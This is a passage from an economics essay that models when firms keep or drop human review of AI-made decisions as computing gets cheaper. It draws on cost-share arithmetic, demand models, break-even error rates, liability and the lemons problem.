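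At METR's $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200. AI use was therefore worth half a day's pay in August and two days' pay in October. OpenAI may well pay its researchers more, which would lower both ratios but not change the fourfold rise. Even if researchers spent every paid hour on review, review's share of the total would have halved, from 67% to 33%.

Researchers spend only part of the day on review. OpenAI's September report describes people setting research priorities, judging which ideas and results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale up or deploy a system. If checking took a quarter of the day, it would cost $300, and its share would have fallen from 33% in August to 11% in October. The quarter is an illustrative guess, but no plausible figure would make review's share rise while spending on machines quadrupled and pay stayed the same.

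These daily totals per person don't measure the cost of one decision. More than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, so part of the growth comes from running more agents. Part also comes from harder work, because OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer tasks than before.

Better models can also make a finished task cheaper by failing less. Agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in March and 35% in October, though a change in which tasks people chose to delegate may explain some of the increase. If a firm reran each failed task until it succeeded, with the same chance of success each time, it would have paid for almost eight attempts per success in March and about three in October. The firm would also need some form of review to recognise failures. In practice, over half of the successful tasks of that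 length in the months before the September report involved at least one human intervention.

The volume of agent work may constrain review at OpenAI more than review's share of the budget does. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from about 3.1 in August. A researcher who spent all day checking agents would have had nineteen minutes for each hour of agent time in August and under eleven in October. An hour of agent time isn't an hour of human work, and much of it may need no checking. But the time available to review each hour fell by almost half in two months, while review's share of the cost also shrank.

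### Which decisions get cheaper

The premise that the machine's cost per decision is falling fits decisions with a fixed input and a fixed standard. An insurer's one-page claim forms, for example, are no longer this year than last year, and neither are the rulings on them. Once a model is accurate enough, the insurer can keep switching to the cheapest model that passes the same test and get most of the savings from falling prices. At the rates of price decline measured for constant quality, human review would go from half the cost of such a decision to 99% in one to three years. Spam filtering, sorting customer messages and checking invoices against orders also have fixed inputs and standards.

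Even there, the cost falls only if the firm chooses to keep the savings. An insurer might instead spend them on a better model, longer reasoning for each claim, or software that helps the reviewers. Prices for flagship models show no clear trend, so a firm that always upgrades may pay about as much for the model's work on each claim as it did two years earlier. Competition pushes firms both to cut costs and to spend on accuracy, since one rival can charge less while another makes fewer mistakes.

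The assumption that AI decisions are getting cheaper fits badly where companies use each improvement to give the AI a harder task. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic, in which Claude diagnoses a broken pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. The machine cost of that one decision includes all the reading, reasoning and testing that came before it, and it rises as agents take on longer repairs. Review is then a small share of the total cost, which gives managers little reason to cut it.

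## Why would cheaper machines make firms drop review?

A fall in machine cost doesn't, by itself, give a firm a better reason to drop review. Skipping the three-minute check saves $2.00 whether the machine's part of the decision costs $2.00 or two cents. For cheaper machines to end review, something else has to happen too. Buyers may compare prices as ratios, firms may grow by reinvesting what they earn, or decisions may multiply until there aren't enough people to check them.

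The rising cost share doesn't belong on that list, because it is the cost ratio written another way. When a firm checks every decision, the cost ratio equals 1 / (1 − *s*), where *s* is review's share of costs, so the ratio rises with the share while the cost gap stays the same. The share matters to competition only if buyers and investors respond to the ratio rather than the gap, and economists have standard models of both.

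Percentage cost targets could end review even at a monopoly, because review's share of costs rises as computing gets cheaper. Suppose head office tells a manager to cut the cost per decision by 20%. At $4.00 per decision, she needs to save 80 cents, and shorter prompts and a cheaper model might be enough. At $2.02, she needs to save 40 cents, but computing costs only two cents, so nearly all of the savings have to come from review.

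Replacing the reviewer with a machine does save more as machines get cheaper. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) defines the saving from automating a task as the worker's wage for it minus the cost of the AI, so the saving rises towards the full wage as the AI's cost falls. Suppose a human review costs $2.00, and a firm replaces it with a check by a second AI model that costs as much as the first model's decision. The firm still has a check, though not by a person, and it saves nothing when each machine decision costs $2.00, $1.80 when it costs $0.20 and $1.98 when it costs $0.02.

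### Buyers who see no difference

In the simplest market, buyers see no difference between a reviewed decision and an unreviewed one and always take the cheaper. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who described it in 1883. If review costs $2.00 per decision and the machine also costs $2.00, the reviewing firm loses money at any price below $4.00. A rival that skips review can charge $3.99, take every customer and make $1.99 on each decision. If the machine cost is $0.02, the reviewing firm can go down to $2.02, but the rival can charge $2.01 and still make $1.99. If a second firm without review enters, the two push the price down to the machine cost. The reviewing firm sells nothing in any of these cases.

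In such a market, firms would have dropped review while computing was still expensive. So where firms do review, something other than price must be protecting it. Buyers may care about the check, mistakes may cost the firm more than reviewers do, or the law may require human review. The cheap rival may also be unable to serve everybody, which leaves some customers for the reviewing firm. Cheaper computing would weaken only this last protection, by letting the rival expand.

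Buyers don't behave this way even when the products are identical. Several companies often host the same open AI model and sell access to it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied such sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models. Hosts charged very different prices for the same model, and in some cases the standard deviation of the prices was 1.7 times their average. From day-to-day price changes, Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that raises its price by 1% loses about 1.1% of its traffic, whereas under Bertrand competition it would lose all of it.

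The elasticity of 1.1 is probably too low for the long run. A seller that faced it permanently would do best to charge about ten times its cost, which is hard to believe of companies that compete to host a free model. The estimate may also overstate how strongly buyers themselves respond to price, because OpenRouter's own software picks the host for many customers, partly by price. But it would have to be very wrong for the true elasticity to be unlimited, as it is in Bertrand's market.

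### Buyers who count dollars

In the logit model, each buyer gives every offer a score. The score goes up with quality, goes down with price, and includes a random amount for personal taste, and the buyer takes the offer with the highest score. If the random amounts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the ratio of two firms' sales depends only on the difference in their scores. For two offers of equal quality that difference is the price gap divided by a scale *d*, in dollars, that measures how little buyers mind paying more:

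reviewed sales / unreviewed sales = *e*^(−price gap / *d*)

With *d* at $1, a firm that charges a dollar more than its rival sells 37% as much. If both firms charge what their decisions cost, the price gap is *rh*, or $2.00, and the reviewing firm sells *e*^(−2) = 13.5% as much as its rival. The formula doesn't include machine cost, *a*, so the figure is 13.5% whether *a* is $2.00, $0.20 or $0.02. The $1 value for *d* is invented, and a different value would change the percentage, but the percentage still wouldn't depend on machine cost.

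Firms normally charge more than cost, but this doesn't change the result in a market of many small firms. Head and Mayer (2023), in *Poor Substitutes?*, show that under logit demand a firm with a tiny market share passes on a cost change dollar for dollar. Both firms here would charge $1 more than cost, so the gap between their prices would still be $2.00.

The reviewing firm does better when the market has only two firms. Under logit demand, a firm's markup is *d* divided by the share of the market it doesn't have, so the cheaper firm, which has more customers, has the larger markup. Suppose every buyer buys from one of the two firms, and neither firm could gain by changing its price. The reviewing firm then adds $1.53 to its cost and its rival adds $2.89. At a machine cost of two cents, they charge $3.55 and $2.91. The rival keeps most of what it saves on reviewers as profit, and the reviewing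 firm sells 53% as much as the rival, again whatever the machine costs.

Buyers may also value human review. If they would pay $1 extra for it, the remaining gap is $1, and in the earlier market of many small firms the reviewing firm sells 37% as much as its rival. If they would pay $2 extra, the two firms sell the same amount.

### Buyers who count ratios

The best-known alternative is constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, which appeared earlier as a description of how producers swap inputs. Here it describes how buyers swap sellers. The ratio of sales depends on the ratio of prices, raised to a power:

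reviewed sales / unreviewed sales = (reviewed price / unreviewed price)^(−*ε*)

If prices equal costs, the price ratio is 1 + *rh*/*a*, which again depends on machine cost. With the elasticity *ε* at 2, the reviewing firm sells a quarter as much as its rival when the ratio is 2, 0.8% as much when it is 11, and 0.01% as much when it is 101. Markups also leave these ratios unchanged, because each firm in a large CES market does best to multiply its cost by the same factor, *ε*/(*ε* − 1), which is 2 here.

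Under CES, cheap machines do eliminate review, even when buyers respond mildly to price. With the elasticity of 1.1 that Demirer and colleagues measured for hosts of the same model, the reviewing firm's sales fall from 46% of its rival's to 7% and then to 0.6% as machines get cheaper.

The table puts the models together, using only figures from the running example and the invented scale and elasticity above. The last row shows how many decisions each firm can produce for the same money, which matters for growth.

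| Reviewing firm's figure as a share of its rival's | Machine cost $2.00 | Machine cost $0.20 | Machine cost $0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, if buyers always take the cheaper | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sales, if buyers count dollars (logit, *d* = $1) | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Sales, if buyers count ratios (CES, *ε* = 2) | 25% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Decisions produced per dollar spent | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

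The choice between logit and CES decides the outcome here because the cost ratio goes from 2 to 101. The two curves nearly coincide for small cost changes, and economists often treat the choice as a matter of convenience. Anderson and de Palma, in *The Logit as a Model of Product Differentiation*, found that the two give very similar predictions. Head and Mayer tested CES against a much more detailed relative of logit, using data on 131 car models sold in the United States in 1990. They simulated a 10% tariff on foreign cars, which is a small change compared with the one here. The domestic share rose by 8.00 percentage points in the detailed model and 7.73 in CES, though the results were this close partly because two errors in CES cancelled out.

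### Which buyers are which

The assumptions each curve makes about buyers are easier to judge than the curves themselves. *Merger Simulation with Nested Logit Demand* (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2013), a guide to predicting how mergers affect prices, sets out both versions in one equation. Under "unit demand", a buyer wants one unit and price enters the equation directly, so price differences matter. Under "constant expenditures", a buyer spends a fixed sum on her preferred product and price enters as a logarithm, so price ratios matter. The paper uses unit demand for cars, since few households buy several cars just because prices are low.

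A person with a water-damaged kitchen is also a unit buyer, since she wants one ruling on one claim. If a $2.00 human check was worth having when the ruling cost $4.00 in all, CES implies that she would refuse to pay the same $2.00 for it once the computer's part became nearly free. It is hard to see why she would, because her loss from a wrong ruling doesn't shrink with the price of computing.

A company with $10,000 to spend on sorting its archive of customer letters is in a different position. It can sort 500,000 letters at two cents each without review, but fewer than 5,000 with review. Money spent on reviewing one letter could have sorted others, and the number of letters given up for each review has risen a hundredfold as machine sorting has become cheaper. The company is therefore right to look at the ratio of review cost to machine cost.

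Even buyers who respond to price ratios compare the whole price of a product. Settling an insurance claim involves letters, inspections and repair estimates as well as a ruling. Suppose these other costs come to $100 per claim. An insurer that reviews its rulings then has a cost of $104.00 per claim against $102.00 for a rival that doesn't when machine cost is high, and $102.02 against $100.02 when it is low. With an elasticity of 2, its sales are 96% of its rival's in both cases. With an elasticity of 10, about as high as one could expect on a comparison website, they are 82% in both. When other costs dominate, the price ratio hardly changes, and CES, like logit, implies that cheaper computing makes no difference. The ratio effect occurs only when a product consists of little besides the machine's decision, such as translation by the page, transcription by the minute or image labelling.

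Averages also hide differences between buyers. If one buyer in twenty refuses unreviewed decisions at any price, and the other nineteen respond to the price ratio with an elasticity of 2, the reviewing firm gets about 5% of its rival's sales, instead of the 0.01% it would get if all twenty responded that way. Similar products compete much more closely than dissimilar ones. In Head and Mayer's car data, a change in the price of the Yugo, a very cheap car, had almost no effect on sales of a large Mercedes. Likewise, a hospital that only considers services with a clinician's check may care little about the price of unchecked ones.

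The market for AI models gives some idea of how business buyers weigh price against quality. On OpenRouter, open models cost about 90% less than closed models that score the same on standard tests, but their share of traffic peaked at 45% in August 2025 and had fallen to 25% by December. If buyers had seen no difference but price, and had responded to price ratios with an elasticity of 2, closed models would have sold 1% as much as open ones. In December they sold three times as much. Demirer and colleagues suggest that tests miss some real differences, or that buyers discount open models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or less customer support. Another explanation, which fits the logit model, is that a price difference of a dollar or two per million tokens comes to a fraction of a cent on a typical request, which is too little for buyers to care about, whereas they would care about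 a $2.00 check on each request.

In 2025 the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly level, because they moved to better models as prices fell. That is mildly encouraging for review, since it shows that businesses will spend savings on quality. But they spent the savings on better models, which are the main alternative to human review. High stakes don't guarantee high spending, either. In late 2025, customers using models for search engine optimisation paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while those using them for legal tasks paid $0.16, less than those using them for translation.

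### Growth from earnings

A firm that reviews its decisions might keep its customers and still grow more slowly than firms that don't. If review costs $2.00 per decision and machine cost is also $2.00, a firm with $1 million to spend can produce 250,000 reviewed decisions or 500,000 unreviewed ones. At a machine cost of $0.20, it can produce about 455,000 or 5 million, and at $0.02, about 495,000 or 50 million. If the firm sells these decisions and reinvests the proceeds in making more, small differences in output compound quickly.

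The economist Milton Friedman described this kind of selection in the 1950s, writing that a business which maximises its returns will prosper and acquire the means to expand, while others lose theirs. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, worked out when this is true. In their basic model, a firm can't borrow and has no outside investors. It buys inputs with its retained earnings and sells the product a period later, and its owner decides how much of the revenue to reinvest. If one owner's return on investment stays far enough above another's, the weaker firm's share of all the capital in the market shrinks to nothing. Survival doesn't depend on what owners like to spend their money on, but it does depend on their patience. This is measured by a discount factor, the weight an owner gives to next period compared with this one, which is multiplied by the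 return. An owner with a factor of 0.95 can keep up with a rival with a factor of 0.90 whose return is about 5% higher, but no amount of patience makes up for a return 101 times higher.

Suppose in the running example that both firms start with equal capital, charge the same price and reinvest everything they earn. Each round, the rival's capital grows relative to the reviewing firm's by a factor equal to the reviewing firm's costs divided by the rival's. The reviewing firm falls below 1% of its rival's size after seven rounds if machine cost is $2.00, after two if it is $0.20, and after one if it is $0.02. Cheaper machines therefore speed up the reviewing firm's decline, but it would happen without them. If customers pay monthly, seven rounds take seven months, so a market that really worked this way would have eliminated its reviewers before computing became cheap.

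Most markets don't, for two reasons. One is that firms can raise money. A reviewing firm with paying customers can borrow the $2.02 it needs for each decision, so its growth depends on its orders rather than its savings. Blume and Easley found that selection weakens when outside investors enter the model. Investors who all foresee profits correctly never fund the less profitable firm, so the market has no such firm to eliminate. Investors who disagree can keep that firm going indefinitely, and those who are wrong don't necessarily run out of money. A fund that believes reviewed decisions will win in the end could support a reviewing firm for a very long time.

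The other reason is that there has to be demand for the 50 million decisions. Reinvesting doesn't increase the number of kitchen floods an insurer has to handle, for example. As firms without review expand, they also push down the price of unreviewed decisions until it barely covers the computing, which leaves nothing extra to reinvest. The growth mechanism applies mostly to new markets, where customers haven't yet settled on a supplier and the first firm to reach them has an advantage.

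Economists who study industries as evolving populations often use a simpler rule called replicator dynamics. A firm gains market share if its fitness is above the market average and loses share if it is below, at a speed that depends on the distance from the average. That speed therefore depends on how one measures fitness. If fitness is the negative of unit cost, the two firms are $2.00 apart at every machine cost, and the reviewing firm always loses share at the same speed. If fitness is decisions per dollar, the gap between the firms grows from 0.25 to 49.5 as machine cost falls from $2.00 to $0.02, and the reviewing firm loses share almost 200 times faster. The rule gives no reason to prefer either measure.

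The evidence for the rule is not strong. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, review the attempts to test it and call the results "at best mixed and at worst contradictory". A study of Italian steelmakers found no convincing sign of selection. Comparisons of productivity across France, Germany, Britain and the United States gave mixed results. The clearest support came from the German market for compact cars, where the researchers measured fitness by the quality a buyer got for the price. That result is somewhat encouraging for firms that keep human review, if buyers can see the quality.

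Cantner and colleagues add a reason why selection can even favor inefficient firms. Firms often supply the same partners for years, and a supplier grows when its customer does. In their simulations, inefficient suppliers expand because they happen to work for successful firms. A company that checks loan decisions for a fast-growing bank would grow with the bank, whatever its costs, for as long as the bank finds switching troublesome.

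### More decisions

When prices fall, people buy more, but the $2.00 check sets a floor under the price of a reviewed decision.

Suppose two separate markets each handle 100,000 decisions a day when machine cost is $2.00 per decision. Firms in one market check every decision, which brings the total cost to $4.00 each, while firms in the other check none and spend only the $2.00. Machine cost then falls to $0.02, and prices fall with costs. The table shows the new volumes for three values of the price elasticity of demand for the whole market, not for a single firm.

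| Price elasticity of the market | Unreviewed decisions a day | Reviewed decisions a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 million | 141,000 | 880 |
| 1 | 10 million | 198,000 | 1,240 |
| 1.5 | 100 million | 279,000 | 1,740 |

In the middle row, Baumol's case of unit-elastic demand, a hundredfold fall in machine cost multiplies unreviewed volume by 100 and reviewed volume by about 2. The number of reviewers doubles from 625. The share of all decisions in the two markets that people check falls from half to under 2%, though a survey of the reviewing firms would show only growth.

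This happens because cheap machines make it worthwhile to decide things that nobody would have paid $2.00 to have decided. It doesn't require the two kinds of firm to compete, or buyers to be indifferent to review. For example, a shop might let a model decide whether each customer photograph is fit to appear beside a product. If each decision is worth five cents to the shop, it made no such decisions before the price fell, so the model's unreviewed decisions don't replace reviewed ones.

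How strongly demand responds to price is uncertain, and the available estimates are for tokens rather than decisions. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, compared use and price across models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But better models cost more and attract more users, which hides some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of the price elasticity rises from 0.55 to 1.08 when they compare sellers of the same model instead of pooling different models. Lisk (2026) estimates an average elasticity of 0.78 for groups of models from the same provider, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the whole market.

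All of these elasticities reflect customers switching sellers as well as changing how much they buy in total, so the elasticity of the whole market must be lower. Demirer and colleagues conclude that price cuts probably don't raise total spending on tokens in the short run. They leave the longer run open, because firms take time to find uses for a cheap model and token use has grown enormously. That makes the table's bottom row unlikely over a few months but possible over several years.

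Review may be one reason why demand for tokens responds so little to price. When computing is 1% of the cost of a reviewed decision, halving the price of tokens makes the decision half a percent cheaper, so hardly anyone orders more. *State of AI* makes a similar point about programmers, for whom a few dollars of computing is trivial compared with the cost of an hour of their time. Demand measured over uses like these would look unresponsive, but it could respond far more in uses that don't involve a person, and those uses would take a growing share of the total.

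### Finding the reviewers

A firm willing to pay for every check may still be unable to get them all done. Reviewing ten million decisions a day at three minutes each takes 500,000 hours, which is 62,500 people working eight hours without a break and making 160 checks each. If people can check carefully for only half a shift, the firm needs 125,000 reviewers. At $40 an hour, the 500,000 hours of review cost $20 million a day, while the computing, at two cents a decision, costs $200,000.

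Firms face this problem when price doesn't limit the number of decisions they have to make. Where each reviewed decision has to sell for at least $2.02, the price holds demand back, and 1,240 reviewers are enough in the unit-elastic case above. But a social network's users pay nothing to post, so the number of posts to judge doesn't fall because judging them is expensive. Banks screening payments for fraud and email services filtering spam are in the same position. These firms have to find the reviewers, lower the review rate or stop accepting the volume.

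Hiring on this scale would also raise the price of a check. The running example holds review at $2.00, which is reasonable for a firm that employs a few hundred reviewers in a large city. A firm that wants 62,500 people who can read a medical claim will have to outbid other employers and train newcomers. If this pushed the full hourly cost of a reviewer from $40 to $50, a check would cost $2.50, and the saving from dropping review would grow after all, by 50 cents a decision. Cheaper machines would cause this indirectly, by multiplying the decisions and so creating a shortage of reviewers.

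## When does checking a decision pay for itself?

Checking a decision pays when the mistakes it prevents would have cost the firm more than the reviewer does. Let *p* be the machine's error rate, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and *L* the loss the firm bears when an error gets through. A check saves the firm *p* × *d* × *L* on average and costs *h*, so a firm that wants the lowest total cost reviews if

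*p* × *d* × *L* > *h*

Machine cost doesn't appear in this rule, because the firm pays for the computing whether or not anyone checks the result.

The break-even error rate, below which a check costs the firm more than it saves, is *h* / (*dL*). In the running example, a check costs $2.00 (*h*). Suppose the reviewer catches half the errors (*d*) and each error that gets through costs the firm $500 (*L*). The break-even rate is then $2.00 / $250, or 0.8%. If the machine errs on 2% of decisions, a check saves $5.00 on average and costs $2.00. When computing costs two cents, review is 99% of the cost of the decision but only 0.4% of the $500 at stake. A manager who looked only at the budget might cut review, which would lose the firm an average of $3.00 per decision.

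Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the version by the statistician W. Edwards Deming. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the fraction of bad parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one, and should inspect none otherwise. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit for $0.30, although only 15 in 100,000 were bad and a repair cost $30. The testing wasted nearly $18 per set. In another, a department store made one mistake per thousand transactions, and checking every transaction was the cheapest policy because a check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500.

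Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. In 1985 Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, compared Deming's rule with several real cases. Practice followed the rule, but in several cases the process never improved enough and full inspection stayed necessary indefinitely. The rule also requires a stable process, which is harder to maintain with AI because a firm that switches models has to measure the error rate again.

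### Error rates and reviewers

How often AI models err depends heavily on the task. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial firms. All four extracted fixed fields from fund documents without a mistake. When the models had to decide whether a closing balance followed from a list of transactions, and report any discrepancy, the best got 1.4% of answers wrong and the worst 68%. With the values above, a firm would drop review of the first task and keep it for the second, though computing costs the same for both. Ahuja generated the documents by script, and they were cleaner than real ones, so error rates at work are probably higher.

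*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version of the rule that allows for reviewers' mistakes, in which review pays only if the machine's error rate exceeds *h*/*L* plus the error rate that remains after review. Suppose reviewed rulings still go wrong 1% of the time, because reviewers miss some errors and overturn some good rulings. The break-even rate becomes 1.4%, so a machine that errs 1.2% of the time isn't worth checking. If reviewed rulings are no more accurate than the machine's own, checking never pays, however large the loss.

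The running example fixes a check at three minutes, but reviewers can choose how long to look. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models that choice with search theory, in which each extra minute of looking is less likely to find an error than the one before. In the paper's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the machine's error rate is above about 0.85%. The best length for a check is about 12 minutes if the machine errs 10% of the time and 4 minutes if it errs 2% of the time. In both cases about 0.85% of decisions are still wrong after the check, because reviewers spend less time looking when they know the machine has improved. Better models therefore save review time, but they don't reduce the number of errors that escape until the firm stops checking altogether.

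All this assumes that the firm knows the error rate, and guessing too low wastes more time than guessing too high. In the same example, if the machine errs more than about 8.5% of the time, a reviewer who thinks it ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes a draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall, because somebody has to deal with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks it ten times less accurate loses 7 minutes. Lijo also tested the effect with an AI as the reviewer. When he told it that the drafts contained ten times fewer errors than they did, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them, compared with none when it knew the true rate. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.85%, a firm needs to check 352 drafts in a row without finding a mistake. That is a small share of the work for an insurer with a million claims a year, but a firm with 500 would have to check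 most of them.

### Buying accuracy with computing

Better accuracy removes a firm's reason to check a decision. Cheaper computing does so only if the firm uses it to improve accuracy, by running a larger model, letting the model reason for longer or having a second model review the result.

Suppose a firm can halve its error rate by spending ten times as much on computing. The tenfold figure is invented, though steeply diminishing returns of this kind are common in AI. A reviewer who catches half the errors achieves the same reduction for $2.00 per decision. If a decision costs $2.00 in computing, the extra computing costs $18.00, so the reviewer is much cheaper. If it costs $0.20, the extra computing costs $1.80, slightly less than the reviewer, and if it costs $0.02, the extra computing costs $0.18. Once the extra computing cuts a machine's error rate from 1.4% to 0.7%, below the break-even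 rate of 0.8%, adding a human check no longer pays for itself. This is a better reason than the rising cost share to expect cheap computing to end review, and it doesn't depend on competition between firms.

But the extra computing has to remove the errors that matter. Catalini and colleagues call using AI to verify AI a "tempting shortcut" that creates false confidence, because models can share blind spots. If they do, a firm that measures its error rate with a second model would underestimate it and stop checking too early.

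Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated the cost of the last gains in accuracy. They trained an image-recognition model further in 80 settings, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of categories, and found that each improvement costs more than the one before. They measured the value of accuracy by how much uncertainty is left for a worker to resolve, and assumed that working time is proportional to that uncertainty. They took typical human error rates for 420 visual tasks, such as screening luggage, from a survey of 3,778 people who knew the jobs. For each task, they then calculated the accuracy that minimises the total cost of AI and remaining labour.

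For firms that build their own systems, about 11% of the pay for these tasks goes to work that is worth automating. Of that, 8.4 percentage points come from partial automation, in which people keep some of the work, and 2.4 from full automation. So when a firm automates, keeping people for the hardest part is usually cheapest, because near-perfect accuracy would cost more than the labour it saves.

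Cheaper computing would only partly weaken this result. Each system carries about $3.5 million in engineering costs over five years, which computing prices don't affect, and labelled images cost about $6 each because people have to label them. Running the finished system costs relatively little, and the model already assumes that computing gets about 18% cheaper every year. At the paper's unit prices, training a small system costs around $190,000 of the $3.8 million total. Free computing would therefore cut the total by only 5%, and few firms that had decided against automation would change their minds.

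But firms that do automate would go further. Training a larger system costs about $19 million at the same prices, and a hundredfold fall in the price of computing would cut that to $190,000. On a task with 500 categories, the larger system takes over 75% of the work, compared with 35% for the small one. These cost estimates are rough, because the paper's listed inputs don't reproduce its price for training. If the true price is much lower, cheaper computing matters less than these estimates suggest in both cases.

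Sharing a system changes the result far more than cheaper computing does. If one system served every firm that does the same task, 95.8% of the pay would be worth automating fully, with no change in computing prices. An insurer that rents a general model by the token is closer to this case than to that of a firm that builds its own, because the model's developer spreads the cost over all its customers. The 11% estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many people such an insurer will keep. Li and colleagues' model also leaves out review, because the people in it do only the part of the task that the AI leaves unfinished.

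### The firm's loss and everyone else's

A firm counts only its own losses when it decides whether to check a decision. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim for a flooded kitchen, it might lose $500 in complaints, appeals and departing customers, while the total loss, including the harm to the family living with mould, might be $5,000. Using the larger figure lowers the break-even error rate from 0.8% to 0.08%. When the actual error rate is between the two, firms drop checks that would be worth keeping if everyone's losses were counted.

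| Machine error rate | A $2.00 check saves the firm | A $2.00 check saves society | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5.00 | $50.00 | The firm checks, as society would want |
| 0.3% | $0.75 | $7.50 | The firm stops, though the check is worth having |
| 0.04% | $0.10 | $1.00 | The check isn't worth having |

In the middle row, the firm gains $1.25 per decision by dropping the check, while society as a whole loses $5.50. The firm's break-even error rate, below which checking costs it more than it saves, is ten times society's. If the machine's error rate halved every year, it would take a little over three years to fall from the firm's break-even rate to society's. During that time, review would be worth having, but firms would have no reason of their own to provide it. Cheaper reviewing would lower both break-even rates in the same proportion, so the firm's would still be ten times society's.

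### What the firm stands to lose

Liability can close the gap by making firms pay for the harm they cause, but it often closes only part of it. If a firm pays the full $5,000 for only one error in ten, because the other victims never notice or never sue, it expects to lose $500 per error and stops checking once the error rate falls to 0.8%. A small company also can't pay out more than it owns, so a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over costs it no more than one that would bankrupt it once. A legal duty to review requires firms to check whether or not checking saves them money.

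Insurance can shrink the firm's loss further. If a policy covers everything above the first $100 of each error, the break-even error rate rises from 0.8% to 4%, unless the insurer charges more to firms that don't review or refuses to cover them. To do either, the insurer has to know which firms review. Otherwise it charges every firm the same premium, which is too high for the firms that review, so they leave and the premium rises.

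A firm may also be able to pass its losses to a supplier by contract. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that companies will hand tasks to outside AI agents when the results are cheap to verify and responsibility can be transferred with the work. Where checking is expensive or responsibility can't be transferred, they expect the company to keep the evidence, review and sign-off in-house. The same firm might outsource document extraction but keep the sign-off on an audit. They illustrate the theory with cases such as legal services and clinical decisions but don't test it. The theory predicts who will control the review but doesn't address how carefully it will be done.

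Errors hurt a firm's reputation only if customers discover them. A diner knows when a meal was bad, but a policyholder whose claim a machine wrongly refused may assume the policy didn't cover it. Economists call such services credence goods, because buyers can't judge their quality even after using them. Many decisions that people now review are of this kind, including medical readings, legal advice and loan refusals.

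### When buyers can't see the review

Buyers might pay for review if they could see it. Suppose that the machine errs 0.3% of the time, the reviewer catches half the errors, and each error costs the buyer $2,000. A check is then worth $3.00 to the buyer and costs the firm $2.00, so both could gain. But the buyer gets the same decision letter whether or not a person looked at the case. If half the firms review, buyers will pay every firm $1.50 extra, which is half the value of a check. A firm that stops reviewing keeps the $1.50 and saves $2.00. Every reviewing firm therefore has a reason to stop, and as firms do, the extra payment falls to zero.

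*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes this problem in the used car market, where sellers know more about the cars than buyers do. In its example, the cars' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. It is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better cars leave the market and buyers still value the average remaining car at less than the price. No cars are sold at any price, even though buyers value each one more than its owner does. A market for decisions wouldn't collapse completely, because an unreviewed ruling is still useful, but reviewed rulings would disappear.

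Buyers could investigate, but that costs money too. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), which is about careful human work competing with AI output, gives them a rule much like the firm's. Investigating pays if the ability to tell careful work from careless, multiplied by the difference in quality, exceeds the cost of investigating. As machines improve, reviewed rulings differ less from unreviewed ones, so buyers stop investigating. Every seller then earns a price that reflects average quality, which may cover the cost of computing but not the cost of careful work. Cheap machines do matter here, because a seller that spends two cents a decision can cover its costs at almost any price.

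Of the remedies Akerlof lists, guarantees are the most useful here because they work even if buyers never see the reviewer. Suppose firms promise $5,000 for every wrong ruling. With an error rate of 0.3%, a firm without review expects to pay out $15.00 per decision. A firm with review pays out $7.50 and spends $2.00 on the check, so it can charge $5.50 less than its rival. But the guarantee rewards accuracy, whether or not it comes from review, so a firm whose machine erred less than 0.08% of the time would spend less by paying the claims and employing no reviewers.

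Brand names and licences, which Akerlof also mentions, help buyers who can't judge the quality of a single purchase, and labels can too. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which people could make decisions themselves, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, or hand them to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Telling people each system's accuracy, while hiding a second measure of its quality, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. It helped less when most of the systems were bad. The paper also cites research on restaurants, where prominent hygiene grades improved kitchens and drew customers to the cleaner ones.

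A "reviewed by a person" label would be harder to rely on than a hygiene grade, because it shows that someone signed, not how carefully they looked. The firm could keep the label and let *d* fall towards zero. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) suggests that proof may help little when sellers have an evident reason to cut corners. In its simulated markets, AI agents played both experts and customers. No customer ever went to an expert, even when customers could verify the service, partly because most experts had set prices that made the cheap service more profitable to provide. AI agents may be more suspicious than human customers, so this is weak evidence about people.

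### Decisions too small to check

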